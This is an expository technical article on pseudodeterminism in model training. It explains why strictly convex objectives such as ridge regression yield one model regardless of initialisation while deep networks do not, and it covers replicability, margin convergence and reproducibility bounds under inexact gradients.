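# Pseudodeterminism in training: why convex problems give one model and deep networks give many

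## What pseudodeterminism means for a trained model

A training procedure is pseudodeterministic if it uses randomness but returns the same model almost every time. The term comes from theoretical computer science, where it describes randomised algorithms whose answers hardly ever depend on their coin tosses. Ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to data and penalises large coefficients, has a single best answer, and a sound method reaches it from any starting point. Deep neural networks generally lack this property, and two training runs on the same data usually produce different parameters. In *Joseph Van Name's Shortform*, a series of notes on the web forum LessWrong, Van Name proposes a general rule that pseudodeterminism is robust for simple objectives, such as those of linear models, and becomes more fragile as objectives become more sophisticated. Whether the rule is true depends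 a good deal on what counts as the same model and what may change between runs.

### How training uses randomness

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A formula that predicts the price of a house from its floor area has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, while a large language model has billions. Training looks for good parameter values using an objective, a function of the parameters that scores the model on a set of examples. An objective that training minimises is called a loss, and one that it maximises is called a fitness. The theory is the same for both, with the signs reversed.

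The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(w) collects the slopes of the loss L in every direction at the current parameters w, and each step moves the parameters a little way downhill:

w_new = w − η ∇L(w),

where the step size η is a small positive number. A local optimum is a point that no nearby point improves on, and a global optimum is one that no point anywhere improves on. Gradient descent sees only the slope under its feet, so it can settle in a local optimum that is not global. The region of starting points from which training reaches a given optimum is the basin of that optimum.

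Training a neural network usually involves two deliberate sources of randomness. The first is the initialisation, meaning the parameter values from which training starts. It is usually random because units that began with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. The second is the mini-batch, a small random subset of the examples. Most training uses one to compute each step because computing a gradient over all the examples takes a lot of computation. A single number, the seed, fixes all of these pseudorandom choices, but it does not fix the order in which graphics processors add numbers. That order may vary between runs and change the rounding, and Ahn, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reproducibility in Optimization* that such errors can produce significantly different models even from the same seed.

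### The definition from computer science

Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, introduced the idea under the name "Bellagio algorithms". According to *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (2025), Huynh and Nordström arrived at it independently, in work on the length of proofs. The setting is a search problem: each input x has a set R(x) of valid solutions, and the algorithm has to find one. In the formulation of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (2012), in *On the possibilities and limitations of pseudodeterministic algorithms*, a randomised algorithm A is pseudodeterministic if every solvable input x has a canonical solution s(x), itself a member of R(x), such that

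Pr[A(x) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3.

The probability is over the algorithm's own coin tosses, with the input held fixed.

Minimum cuts, the example in *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025), show how pseudodeterminism differs from ordinary randomised search. A minimum cut is a smallest set of links whose removal splits a network in two. In a ring of ten computers, removing any two links does this, so there are 45 minimum cuts. An ordinary randomised algorithm succeeds if it returns any of the 45, and it may return a different one the next time it runs. A pseudodeterministic algorithm has to return the same one on almost every run. Two parties who run it separately with different random bits will therefore almost always get the same answer, which is why Gat and Goldwasser wanted it for generating cryptographic keys and parameters in distributed settings.

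The exact figure of 2/3 doesn't matter, because repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote raises it. Suppose a procedure returns model A with probability 2/3. If we run it three times and keep whichever model appears at least twice, the chance of ending with A is (2/3)³ + 3(2/3)²(1/3) = 20/27, or 74%. Nine runs give 86%. In general, the chance that A fails to win a majority of t runs is at most e^(−t/18), so 83 runs are enough for 99% and 166 for 99.99%. Goldreich (2025) notes in *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms* that this method is not available for randomised search in general. If every run returns a different valid answer, as when a hundred training runs produce a hundred different networks, no answer wins a majority.

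Two further facts from Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron carry over to training. If a problem has only one valid solution, any randomised algorithm that reliably solves it is pseudodeterministic. Other problems are easy to solve with a randomised algorithm, but no algorithm can reliably return the same solution on every run. One example is to output a string that is twice as long as the input and that no short program can generate. A random string almost always qualifies, but an algorithm that kept returning one particular string would amount to a short program for that string, which would disqualify it.

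To apply the definition to training, let the input x consist of the data, the architecture, the objective and the step sizes, which all stay fixed. The coin tosses are the initialisation and the order of the mini-batches. R(x) is the set of acceptable models, which can be either the global optima alone or all models whose loss is low enough.

### A definition by counting optima

Van Name instead calls training by gradient ascent or descent pseudodeterministic if the objective has exactly one local optimum. The trained model then contains no information from the initialisation. It is also the best model available, if a best one exists, because a global optimum is always a local optimum and there is only one local optimum.

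Weaker versions of the condition are useful where symmetry rules out a single optimum. One allows many local optima if they all have the same value, and another allows them if symmetries of the objective map each to every other. Neither version guarantees that the optima give the same model. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has two minima, w = 1 and w = −1, both of value zero, and changing the sign of w turns one into the other. If the model predicts w²x from the input x, both minima give the same predictions. But if the model predicts wx, and the objective depends only on the size of the prediction, the two minima give opposite predictions on every input. A symmetry of the objective is therefore harmless only when it is also a parameter symmetry, which is a change of the parameters that leaves the model's function unchanged.

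The number of optima is a property of the objective, while the Gat–Goldwasser definition concerns what a procedure returns, and having a single optimum neither implies pseudodeterminism nor follows from it. Suppose a loss has two minima, and each run starts at a point drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and ends at the bottom of the basin where it began. If the basin of the worse minimum is an interval of length 0.01, then 99.5% of runs return the better minimum. The procedure is pseudodeterministic by any practical standard, although the objective has two local optima. If the basins were exchanged, 99.5% of runs would return the worse minimum. The procedure would still be pseudodeterministic for the task of finding some local minimum, but it would not solve the task of finding the global one.

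A single optimum does not make training pseudodeterministic if the procedure fails to reach it. The loss w²/2 has its only minimum at zero, and each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, two runs that start one unit apart are still 0.35 apart after ten steps, so the result at that point clearly depends on the initialisation. After a hundred steps they are about 0.00003 apart. With η = 2.1, each step multiplies the gap by −1.1, so the runs diverge. Mini-batches make convergence harder, since every batch has a slightly different minimum and a constant step size keeps the parameters moving among them. Van Name finds pseudodeterminism harder to attain with mini-batches and suggests that each update might have to use all the data. Even when gradient descent on w²/2 converges with η = 0.1, the gap never reaches zero in finitely many steps, so for real-valued parameters "the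 same" has to mean equal within a stated tolerance or after rounding.

### Four grades of sameness

The strictest reading of "the same model" is that all the weights are equal. This is too strict for neural networks. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' activities. Swapping two hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them, changes the list of weights but not the sum. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, about 10^158. Glukhov (2024), in *Permutative redundancy and uncertainty of the objective in deep learning*, describes an astronomical number of equivalent optima for this reason. Reordering the units does not produce a meaningfully different model, so the next strictest reading is that the weights are equal up to a parameter symmetry.

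Equality of function is a looser grade still, meaning that the two models give the same output for every input. This can hold even when no symmetry relates their weights. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. The loosest grade is equal accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of examples can disagree on 20% of them if they make mistakes on different examples. Comparing accuracies would miss this disagreement, but it shows up in the prediction difference, which is how much two models trained in the same way disagree on individual unseen examples.

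Each grade implies the looser ones below it but none of the stricter ones above. The weaker versions of the optimum-counting condition guarantee different grades. An optimum that is unique up to a parameter symmetry guarantees the same function, while a unique optimal value guarantees only the same score. Ahn and colleagues distinguish reproducibility of parameters, predictions and losses, and choose to measure parameters. They do so partly because the general convex problems they study involve no predictions, and partly because in many applications a small change in the parameters can change the predictions only a little, so a guarantee about parameters also limits differences in predictions. They also cite experiments in which two runs reached nearly the same loss but made very different predictions on test examples. The choice is less clear for a deep network, because reordering its hidden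 units can move it far in parameter space without changing the function it computes.

### Measuring partial success

The collision probability, the chance that two independent runs return the same model, measures where a training procedure falls between returning one model every time and returning a new model every time. If the possible models have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the collision probability is C = p₁² + p₂² + …. If p is the probability of the most common model, C is at least p². It is also at most p, because no term pᵢ² exceeds p·pᵢ and the pᵢ sum to one. A procedure that just meets the 2/3 threshold therefore has a collision probability of at least 4/9, and a collision probability above 2/3 proves that some model comes up in more than two thirds of runs. The fraction of matching pairs among several runs estimates C. For example, ten runs form 45 pairs; if eight runs agree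 on one model and the other two agree on another, then 28 + 1 = 29 pairs match, or about 64%.

Goldreich observes that for many natural randomised algorithms, the probability that two runs agree is exponentially small. Van Name uses the same probability to argue that the only failure of pseudodeterminism observed in a family of nearly linear models was mild, since two runs still had a high chance of agreeing. Any such probability needs to be reported with the definition of agreement used, because for the same set of networks it could be zero if agreement means equal weights and close to one if it means equal accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

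Goldreich calls an algorithm m-pseudodeterministic if every solvable input has a set of at most m valid solutions, and the output falls in that set with probability at least (m + 1)/(m + 2). For m = 1 this is the original definition. Allowing two answers instead of one can make a large difference, and the standard example is estimating an average. Suppose an algorithm uses sampling to estimate the average of a function to within 0.01, then rounds the estimate to the nearest tenth. If the true average is 0.32, the output is always 0.3, but if it is 0.25, the output is either 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the sample, and both are acceptable. When the function is defined on all strings of n bits, an algorithm with a single canonical answer needs a number of queries exponential in n, while the number needed with two answers does not depend on n.

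### Neighbouring properties

Deterministic training gives bit-identical results on every run because the seed, the order of the data and the arithmetic are all fixed. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) tests for this by training twice on the same hardware and comparing a digital fingerprint of all the parameters. Changing the machine often breaks the match. According to *The Order Is The Message* (2026), its experimental framework should give bit-identical results in an identical environment, but only statistically similar results on different hardware. The result of deterministic training depends on both the data and the seed, whereas the result of pseudodeterministic training depends only on the data.

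Ahn and colleagues use "reproducibility" to describe how much results differ between runs of the same code on the same data. They measure this by the squared distance between the two solutions, and they include differences caused by rounding errors as well as by deliberate randomness. Pseudodeterminism is close to the limiting case in which that distance is almost always zero.

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call an algorithm ρ-reproducible if two runs on independent samples from the same source, with the same internal randomness, return identical outputs with probability at least 1 − ρ. They later renamed this property replicability, and *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) uses the same definition under that name. Replicability swaps the roles that data and randomness play in pseudodeterminism. *Reusing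 Samples in Variance Reduction* (Jin, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025) formally describes a pseudodeterministic output as a function of the input and a replicable output as a function of the seed.

Suppose two laboratories estimate the same average from their own samples and get results 0.01 apart. To round their results, they divide the number line into intervals of width 0.1, at a shared random offset, and each reports the midpoint of the interval containing its estimate. Their reports differ only if a boundary lies between the two estimates, which has probability 0.01/0.1, or 10%. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that for estimates of this kind the number of samples needed grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the chance of disagreement, so halving ρ requires four times the data. The procedure is replicable but not pseudodeterministic, because a new offset changes the answer on the same data. Ridge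 regression, by contrast, returns the same answer whenever it is run on the same dataset, but its answer changes slightly with each fresh dataset.

Without the shared offset, no accurate algorithm can reliably give exactly the same estimate on fresh data, even for the bias of a coin. Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023) prove this in *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* by considering a chain of coins whose biases rise in tiny steps. Neighbouring coins produce almost indistinguishable tosses, so an algorithm with one canonical estimate per coin must give neighbours the same estimate. The first and last coins must then share an estimate too, although their biases are too far apart for one number to be accurate for both. Allowing two estimates per coin removes the contradiction. For d coins at once, the minimum is d + 1. Dixon and colleagues call such algorithms list-replicable;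 they are the fresh-data counterpart of Goldreich's short lists. According to *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025), if outputs need only be approximately equal, estimating a mean no longer requires shared randomness, though harder learning tasks still do.

Stability limits how much the output changes when a single training example changes. Differential privacy is a strict form of stability in which replacing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. This is hard to combine with pseudodeterminism. If two datasets differ in one example and have different canonical models, the first dataset's model has probability at least 2/3 on the first dataset and at most 1/3 on the second, so e^ε must be at least 2. If ε is below ln 2, about 0.69, a pseudodeterministic procedure must therefore have the same canonical model for any two datasets that differ in one example,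 and hence for all datasets of a given size.

### Two awkward cases

A procedure that ignores its data and always returns zero for every weight is perfectly reproducible but useless. Ahn and colleagues raise the example of a constant output, and exclude it by comparing only procedures that come close to an optimal solution. The Gat–Goldwasser definition excludes it by requiring the canonical answer to be valid. The other awkward case is a deep network whose programmer has written the random seed into the code.

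| Property | What may change between runs | Always-zero procedure | Deep network with a fixed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | nothing | holds | holds if the arithmetic is fixed too |
| Pseudodeterminism (Gat–Goldwasser) | the algorithm's coin tosses | fails, unless zero is a valid solution | holds trivially if the result is acceptable and the arithmetic is fixed |
| Exactly one local optimum (Van Name) | not applicable: concerns the objective only | unaffected by the procedure | generally fails |
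| Replicability | the whole sample | holds | no guarantee |
| Stability | one example | holds | no guarantee |

The fixed-seed network trivially passes the Gat–Goldwasser test, because fixing the seed makes training deterministic and, as Goldreich and colleagues remark, every deterministic algorithm that solves a problem is pseudodeterministic. But the choice of 42 over 43 was arbitrary, and another programmer would have chosen a different seed and got a different network. So for training, the seed has to count as part of the algorithm's randomness even when someone has fixed it. The test is to change the seed, train again on the same data, and compare the two models at a stated grade of sameness.

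## Why strictly convex training ends in one model

Ridge regression passes this test because of the shape of its loss. A loss L is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points:

L(θu + (1 − θ)v) ≤ θL(u) + (1 − θ)L(v)

for all parameter vectors u and v and every θ between 0 and 1. It is strictly convex if the left side is strictly smaller whenever u and v differ and θ is neither 0 nor 1.

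### At most one minimum

Every local minimum of a convex function is global. Suppose that w is a local minimum and that some other point z has a lower loss. The point a fraction θ of the way from w to z has a loss of at most (1 − θ)L(w) + θL(z), which is less than L(w). Since θ can be as small as we like, there are points with a lower loss arbitrarily close to w, which contradicts the assumption that w is a local minimum. Udell (2025) proves this in *Optimality conditions and convexity* and concludes that a method that only follows the slope can find the global minimum of a convex loss, and that a zero gradient proves that it has.

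A strictly convex loss also has at most one minimum. If two different points both had the lowest loss, the loss at their midpoint would be even lower, which is impossible.

A strictly convex loss may have no minimiser. Davenport (2021) gives the example of e^(−w), which keeps falling towards zero as w grows but never reaches it. Strong convexity rules this out. A loss is μ-strongly convex if it curves upward by at least μ in every direction or, equivalently, if L(w) − (μ/2)‖w‖² is still convex. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, state that every continuous, strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser.

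The difference between strict and strong convexity also affects how long training takes. The loss w⁴/4 is strictly convex and has its only minimum at w = 0, but its curvature there is zero. With a step size of 0.1, two runs that start at 1 and −1 are still 0.43 apart after 100 steps and 0.045 apart after 10,000. On w²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere, the gap is almost zero after 100 steps.

### How two runs come together

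For a strongly convex loss, we can calculate how fast gradient descent loses the information in its starting point. One more assumption is necessary, that the loss is M-smooth: the gradient changes by at most M times the distance between two points. The curvature in every direction then lies between μ and M. Let u_t and v_t be the parameters of two runs after t steps. Subtracting one update from the other gives

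u_{t+1} − v_{t+1} = (u_t − v_t) − η(∇L(u_t) − ∇L(v_t)).

The next step of the derivation, which follows *Shadowing Properties of Optimization Algorithms* (2019), rewrites the difference between the gradients as H(u_t − v_t). Here H is the average, along the line between the two points, of the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of H, which are its curvatures along its principal directions, all lie between μ and M. Therefore

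u_{t+1} − v_{t+1} = (I − ηH)(u_t − v_t).

If η is at most 1/M, every eigenvalue of I − ηH lies between 0 and 1 − ημ, so each step multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 − ημ. After t steps,

‖u_t − v_t‖ ≤ (1 − ημ)^t ‖u_0 − v_0‖.

A run that starts at the minimum stays there, because the gradient is zero. Every other run therefore approaches the minimum at this rate. One of the convergence proofs in Garrigos and Gower uses this argument.

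Suppose that μ = 0.1, M = 10 and η = 0.1, so each step shrinks the gap by at least 1%. Two runs that start 10 apart are within a millionth of each other after about 1,600 steps. If they start 100 apart, they take only about 230 more. The number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio of M to μ but only with the logarithm of the starting distance, so a large ratio adds many more steps than a distant start does.

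The argument extends in part to mini-batches. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) points out that if the loss on each batch is strongly convex, every mini-batch update is a contraction for a small enough step size. Two runs that see the same batches in the same order will therefore converge to each other from any pair of starting points, even if a constant step size keeps both moving indefinitely. Their eventual path still depends on the batch order, but not on the initialisation.

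Without strong convexity, the guarantee is weaker. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) proves that on any smooth convex loss, a gradient step with η below 2/M never moves two runs further apart. But the step may not bring them closer, and the gap doesn't change in a direction where the loss is flat.

### What "robust" means for a convex loss

For convex losses, we can give Van Name's word "robust" an exact meaning by listing the changes that pseudodeterminism withstands.

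The squared error of a linear model on one example, ½(w·x − y)², is a convex function of w for every input x and target y, because the prediction w·x is linear in w. Sums of convex functions are convex, so the total loss is convex for every dataset. The model has to be linear in its weights but not in its inputs, so the same result holds for w₁x + w₂x² + w₃ sin x. Neural networks are not linear in their weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a convex loss remains convex as a function of the network's outputs, but the outputs depend on the weights in a way that generally destroys convexity in the weights.

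Adding a convex penalty to a convex loss gives a convex objective, and if either part is μ-strongly convex, so is the sum. The ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is λ-strongly convex, so adding it to any convex loss, on any dataset, gives an objective with exactly one minimum.

Small errors in the gradient have small effects. Suppose that a method uses a gradient with a consistent error e, of size at most δ, and settles at a point w′ where ∇L(w′) + e = 0. The true gradient there has size at most δ. If w* is the true minimum, strong convexity gives

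μ‖w′ − w*‖² ≤ ∇L(w′)·(w′ − w*) ≤ δ‖w′ − w*‖,

and dividing by μ‖w′ − w*‖ shows that the minimum has moved by at most δ/μ. The same bound covers a change to the data. Replacing one of 10,000 examples in an average loss, when no example's gradient is longer than 1, changes the gradient by at most 0.0002. With μ = 0.1, the trained model moves by at most 0.002.

A small change to a non-convex loss can move its global minimum far. For example, (w² − 1)² has equal minima at w = 1 and w = −1. Adding 0.001w makes the minimum near −1 the global one, while subtracting 0.001w makes it the one near 1. The gradients of these two losses differ by only 0.002, but their global minima are about 2 apart. On a strongly convex loss with μ = 8, the curvature of (w² − 1)² at its minima, the same change in gradient would move the minimum by at most 0.00025.

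### Why convexity alone is not enough

A quadratic loss has exactly one minimum if it curves upward in every direction. If it is convex but flat in some direction, it may have many minima or none (Princeton lecture notes, 2018). Flat directions are common in practice, and even a model with two weights can have one.

Take a linear model with a single training example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. Its loss is

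½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)².

Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 is a global minimum. Both components of the gradient equal w₁ + w₂ − 2, so each step changes the two weights by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ never changes. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (4, 0) keeps its difference of 4, so it ends at (3, −1). Both models predict 2 on the training example, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.

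If each initial weight comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, two runs disagree about the input (1, 0) by 0.8 on average. This disagreement can't be seen in the training loss. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining training error, so from any starting point about 0.001% of the initial error is left after 50 steps. Garrigos and Gower note that least squares in general has a property that makes its loss fall at a geometric rate, even if it has infinitely many solutions. This example also satisfies Van Name's weaker condition that all optima have the same value. Adding c to one weight and subtracting it from the other is a symmetry of the loss, and it can turn any optimum into any other. But it is not a parameter symmetry, because it changes the predictions.

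The same thing happens with any number of weights. Put the training inputs into the rows of a matrix A and the targets into a vector y. The gradient of ½‖Aw − y‖² is Aᵀ(Aw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. No step can therefore change the part of w that is perpendicular to all of the inputs. Directions of this kind form the null space of A. When there are more weights than examples, so that the model can fit the data exactly, gradient descent with suitable step sizes converges to

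w_∞ = w⁺ + P w_0,

where w⁺ is the solution with the smallest norm, w_0 is the initialisation and P keeps only its null-space part. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) derives this formula. The null-space part can be most of the initialisation. With 1,000 weights, 100 linearly independent training inputs and a random start that favours no direction, 90% of the squared length of the initialisation survives training, on average.

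More examples don't always remove the problem. If a dataset records every length in both metres and centimetres, one feature is always 100 times the other, and the loss has a flat direction however many examples there are. Garrigos and Gower show that a least-squares loss is strongly convex if and only if no nonzero change to the weights leaves all the training predictions unchanged, which means that no feature is a linear combination of the others on the training data.

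Nearly dependent features satisfy this condition, but a run can still stop far from the minimum. Suppose the two-weight model gets a second training example, with input (1, 0.9). The loss now has a single minimum, but its curvature in the flattest direction is only 0.0026. With a step size of 0.1, 77% of the gap between two runs in that direction remains after 1,000 steps, and 7% after 10,000.

One remedy is to choose the start carefully. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) proves that a run started from any combination of the training inputs converges to w⁺, if it converges. In the two-weight example, runs from (0, 0) and (3, 3) both end at (1, 1). Zero is the simplest start, and it is safe for a linear model, which has no hidden units that need different initial weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer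 and colleagues, 2017) states that momentum and mini-batches do not change which solution gradient descent selects in underdetermined least squares. Choosing the start this way makes the procedure pseudodeterministic but does not change the objective, so a run that starts from a point that is not a combination of the training inputs will end at a different model.

### What the ridge penalty changes

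Adding a ridge penalty changes the objective itself. With λ = 0.1, the loss of the two-weight model becomes

½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + (0.1/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

At the minimum, both components of the gradient are zero:

(w₁ + w₂ − 2) + 0.1w₁ = 0 and (w₁ + w₂ − 2) + 0.1w₂ = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that w₁ = w₂, and substituting this back gives 2.1w₁ = 2. Every run therefore ends at about (0.952, 0.952), including the run from (4, 0) that ended at (3, −1) without the penalty. With a step size of 0.1, each step now multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 0.99. In the run from (4, 0), this difference starts at 4 and shrinks to 1.46 after 100 steps and 0.0002 after 1,000.

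A smaller penalty lets the model fit its training data more closely, but training then takes longer to remove the effect of initialisation. The model now predicts 1.905 on its training example, where the target is 2. A penalty of λ = 0.001 would reduce this error to 0.001, but each step would then multiply w₁ − w₂ by 0.9999, so training would need about 100 times as many steps to shrink the initial difference by the same factor. As λ shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches w⁺, the solution that an unpenalised run reaches from a zero start. With a small ridge penalty, training for long enough from any start therefore gives almost the same model as unpenalised training from zero.

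Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) build algorithms on this principle in *Optimal Guarantees for Algorithmic Reproducibility and Gradient Complexity in Convex Optimization*. They add a penalty that makes a convex problem strongly convex, then solve the new problem. Since it has only one solution, two runs that each get within a distance r of that solution are at most 2r apart. The same penalty is common in neural networks, where it is called weight decay, but it does not generally make their loss convex.

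### Classification without a finite minimum

Logistic regression is a linear model for sorting examples into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. It gives an input x the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) of being in class y = 1, and training minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over the examples. The data are linearly separable if some w gives w·x the correct sign on every training example. Doubling such a w reduces the loss on every example, so no finite w minimises the loss, and gradient descent never converges to a set of weights.

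The direction of the weights does settle, however, and for a classifier it is the direction that determines which side of the boundary an input falls on. Soudry and colleagues prove that for any separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small step size,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, the shortest w for which y w·x is at least 1 on every training example. Its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. The remainder ρ(t) is bounded for almost all datasets and always grows more slowly than log t, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ.

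This happens because each example contributes to the gradient with a weight of about e^(−y w·x) once the model classifies it confidently. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary come to outweigh the others by an exponentially large factor, so the updates become combinations of those few examples. The initial weights have a fixed size, so they become negligible beside the growing sum of updates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the maximum margin plays the role here that the minimum norm plays in linear regression. But training reaches the maximum-margin direction from every starting point, while in regression it reaches the minimum-norm solution only from suitable ones.

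The direction of the weights converges extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the error in the direction usually shrinks only as 1/log t. For example, we can train the two-weight model as a classifier on the single input (1, 1), with class y = 1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), and a run from (0, 0) follows it exactly. A run from (4, 0) keeps the difference of 4 between its weights, as before, while their sum grows. With a step size of 0.1, its direction is 36° from (1, 1) after 1,000 steps and 18° after a million. Getting within 1° would take about 10^100 steps.

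The two models assign the input (1, −2) to different classes until the second run has taken about 810,000 steps. On the input (1, −1), which lies on the limiting boundary, the first run always gives a probability of 50% and the second always gives 98%. Convergence in direction therefore guarantees that the models eventually classify inputs off the boundary the same way, but not that they give the same probabilities.

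Common stopping rules make training less likely to get near the limit. Soudry and colleagues show that if the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises in proportion to log t, even while the classification error may still be improving. Someone who stops training when the validation loss starts to rise will therefore often stop while the direction still depends on the initialisation.

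The result also depends on the loss and the algorithm. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends it to a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power, and shows that it fails for losses with heavier tails. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, classified all the training examples correctly but had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes over the data. Soudry and colleagues also cite follow-up work in which the limiting direction of AdaGrad, another adaptive method, could depend on the initial point and the step size.

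A ridge penalty solves this problem too. With λ = 0.1, the two-weight classifier has a single finite minimum at about (1.06, 1.06), and gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to it from any starting point.

### Which linear models are pseudodeterministic

The table applies these results to common linear models, assuming that training runs until it converges and that the gradients are accurate. Ahn and colleagues show that inexact gradients can make runs end in different models even if there is only one minimum.

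| Model | Same weights from every start? | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Sometimes | Only if no feature is a linear combination of the others on the training data |
| Ridge regression | Yes | Any dataset, any λ above zero |
| Lasso (penalty on absolute values) | Sometimes | Guaranteed if no feature is a linear combination of the others |
| Logistic regression, overlapping classes | Sometimes | Only if no feature is a linear combination of the others |
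| Logistic regression, separable classes | No | Gradient descent reaches the same direction, but only in the limit |
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | Yes | Any dataset, any λ above zero |
| Support vector machine | Weights yes, intercept sometimes | The usual penalty does not cover the intercept |

"Overlapping" here means that no boundary separates the classes, even if it may pass through some of the examples.

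The lasso shows that a convex penalty does not always produce a unique solution. Its penalty is proportional to |w₁| + |w₂|, which is convex but has straight stretches. If we add 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|) to the loss of the two-weight regression, every pair of non-negative weights with a sum of 1.9 is optimal. These pairs include (1.9, 0) and (0, 1.9), which predict 1.9 and 0 on the input (1, 0). Someone who used the lasso to find out which feature matters could get either answer. Adding even a small ridge penalty leaves a single solution, with equal weights.

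A support vector machine penalises each example by max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where b is the intercept, and adds a ridge penalty on w alone. With one feature, training inputs 1 and −1 labelled 1 and −1, and λ = 4, the loss is lowest when w = 0.5 and b is anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. The boundary between the classes can therefore lie anywhere from one training input to the other. A small penalty on b would make b zero and put the boundary halfway between the inputs.

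## How closely convex runs agree when computation is inexact

The uniqueness results for strictly convex losses describe where training would end if it ran forever with exact gradients. Real runs stop after finitely many steps, estimate gradients from mini-batches, round their arithmetic, and may start from slightly different points. Any of these can give two runs different models, even if the loss has exactly one minimum.

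Suppose two runs minimize the loss w²/2 by gradient descent with a constant step size η, and mini-batch sampling adds independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1 to each run's gradients. Both runs end up fluctuating around the minimum at zero, and the root-mean-square gap between them settles at √(2η/(2 − η)), which is 0.32 for η = 0.1 and 0.032 for η = 0.001. The smaller step size brings the runs ten times closer, but they need about 100 times as many steps for the effect of their starting points to fade. Ahn and colleagues show that a trade-off of this kind between computation and reproducibility holds for convex losses in general.

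### A framework for inexact training

Their framework covers methods that get information about the loss only from its gradients. A method must be ε-accurate, meaning that its final loss is on average within ε of the lowest possible. Errors of size δ can enter in three ways. Mini-batch noise is random, averages to zero and has a mean squared length of at most δ². A rounding error has a length of at most δ but can point in any direction, including the same direction at every step. With an inexact start, the gradients are exact but each run begins up to δ away from a common reference point.

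The deviation is the largest squared distance between the final parameters of two runs, over all losses in the class. Runs on an ordinary loss may therefore agree much more closely. The table gives the order of the smallest deviation that a method can guarantee after T steps. It omits constant factors, including those that depend on the slopes and curvatures of the loss. In the table, c is a positive constant.

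| Convex loss | Mini-batch noise | Rounding errors | Inexact start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | δ²/(Tε²) | δ²/ε² | δ² |
| Smooth, strongly convex | min(δ²/T, ε) | min(δ², ε) | min(e^(−cT)δ², ε) |
| Non-smooth | 1/(Tε²) | 1/(Tε²) + δ²/ε² | 1/(Tε²) + δ² |
| Non-smooth, strongly convex | min(1/T, ε) | min(1/T + δ², ε) | min(1/T, ε) |

Gradient descent with small enough steps attains every entry. The matching lower bounds apply to any method that reaches its final parameters by subtracting a weighted sum of past gradients from the starting point. Such methods include gradient descent with momentum but not adaptive methods such as AdaGrad.

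### Smooth losses

To see where δ²/(Tε²) comes from, consider a loss with a slope of only about ε. The step sizes must add up to about 1/ε for the parameters to move a fixed distance, so each of T equal steps has size about 1/(Tε). On a smooth convex loss, exact gradient steps of this size do not move two runs apart, so only the noise separates them. It adds about δ²/(Tε)² to their expected squared distance at each step, or about δ²/(Tε²) over T steps.

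Ahn and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable by constructing a loss that slopes in one direction and is flat in T others. The slope is at most 8ε and the parameters have to move by at least 1/2, so the step sizes must add up to at least 1/(16ε). The noise at each step points along a different flat direction, where no later gradient corrects it, so the squared displacement is δ² times the sum of the squared step sizes. For a given total step size, that sum is smallest when all T steps are equal, so the squared displacement is at least δ²/(256Tε²).

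With ε = 0.01, training with noisy gradients usually takes on the order of 1/ε² = 10,000 steps. The two solutions can then differ by a distance of order δ, and reducing this to a tenth of that takes a million steps. If ε is at most of order δ², no method can do better, because finding the minimum amounts to estimating an unknown number from noisy measurements. The limit is the same even if each query returns the whole loss function of a random example instead of a single gradient, so variance reduction, which reuses earlier gradients to cancel noise, doesn't improve it.

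Taking more steps does not help against rounding errors, because the errors may not average out. If every error points along the same flat direction and the step sizes must add up to about 1/ε, the parameters drift by about δ/ε, however small each step is. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the drift is about 0.01, and only more accurate arithmetic would reduce it.

The δ² for inexact starts reflects the gaps that gradient descent leaves unchanged in flat directions, so the bound guarantees similar trained models only when the starts are close together. Suppose two random starts have 1,000 weights each, and every weight is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The starts are then about 45 apart, and the bound allows the trained models to be about 45 apart too.

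### Losses with kinks

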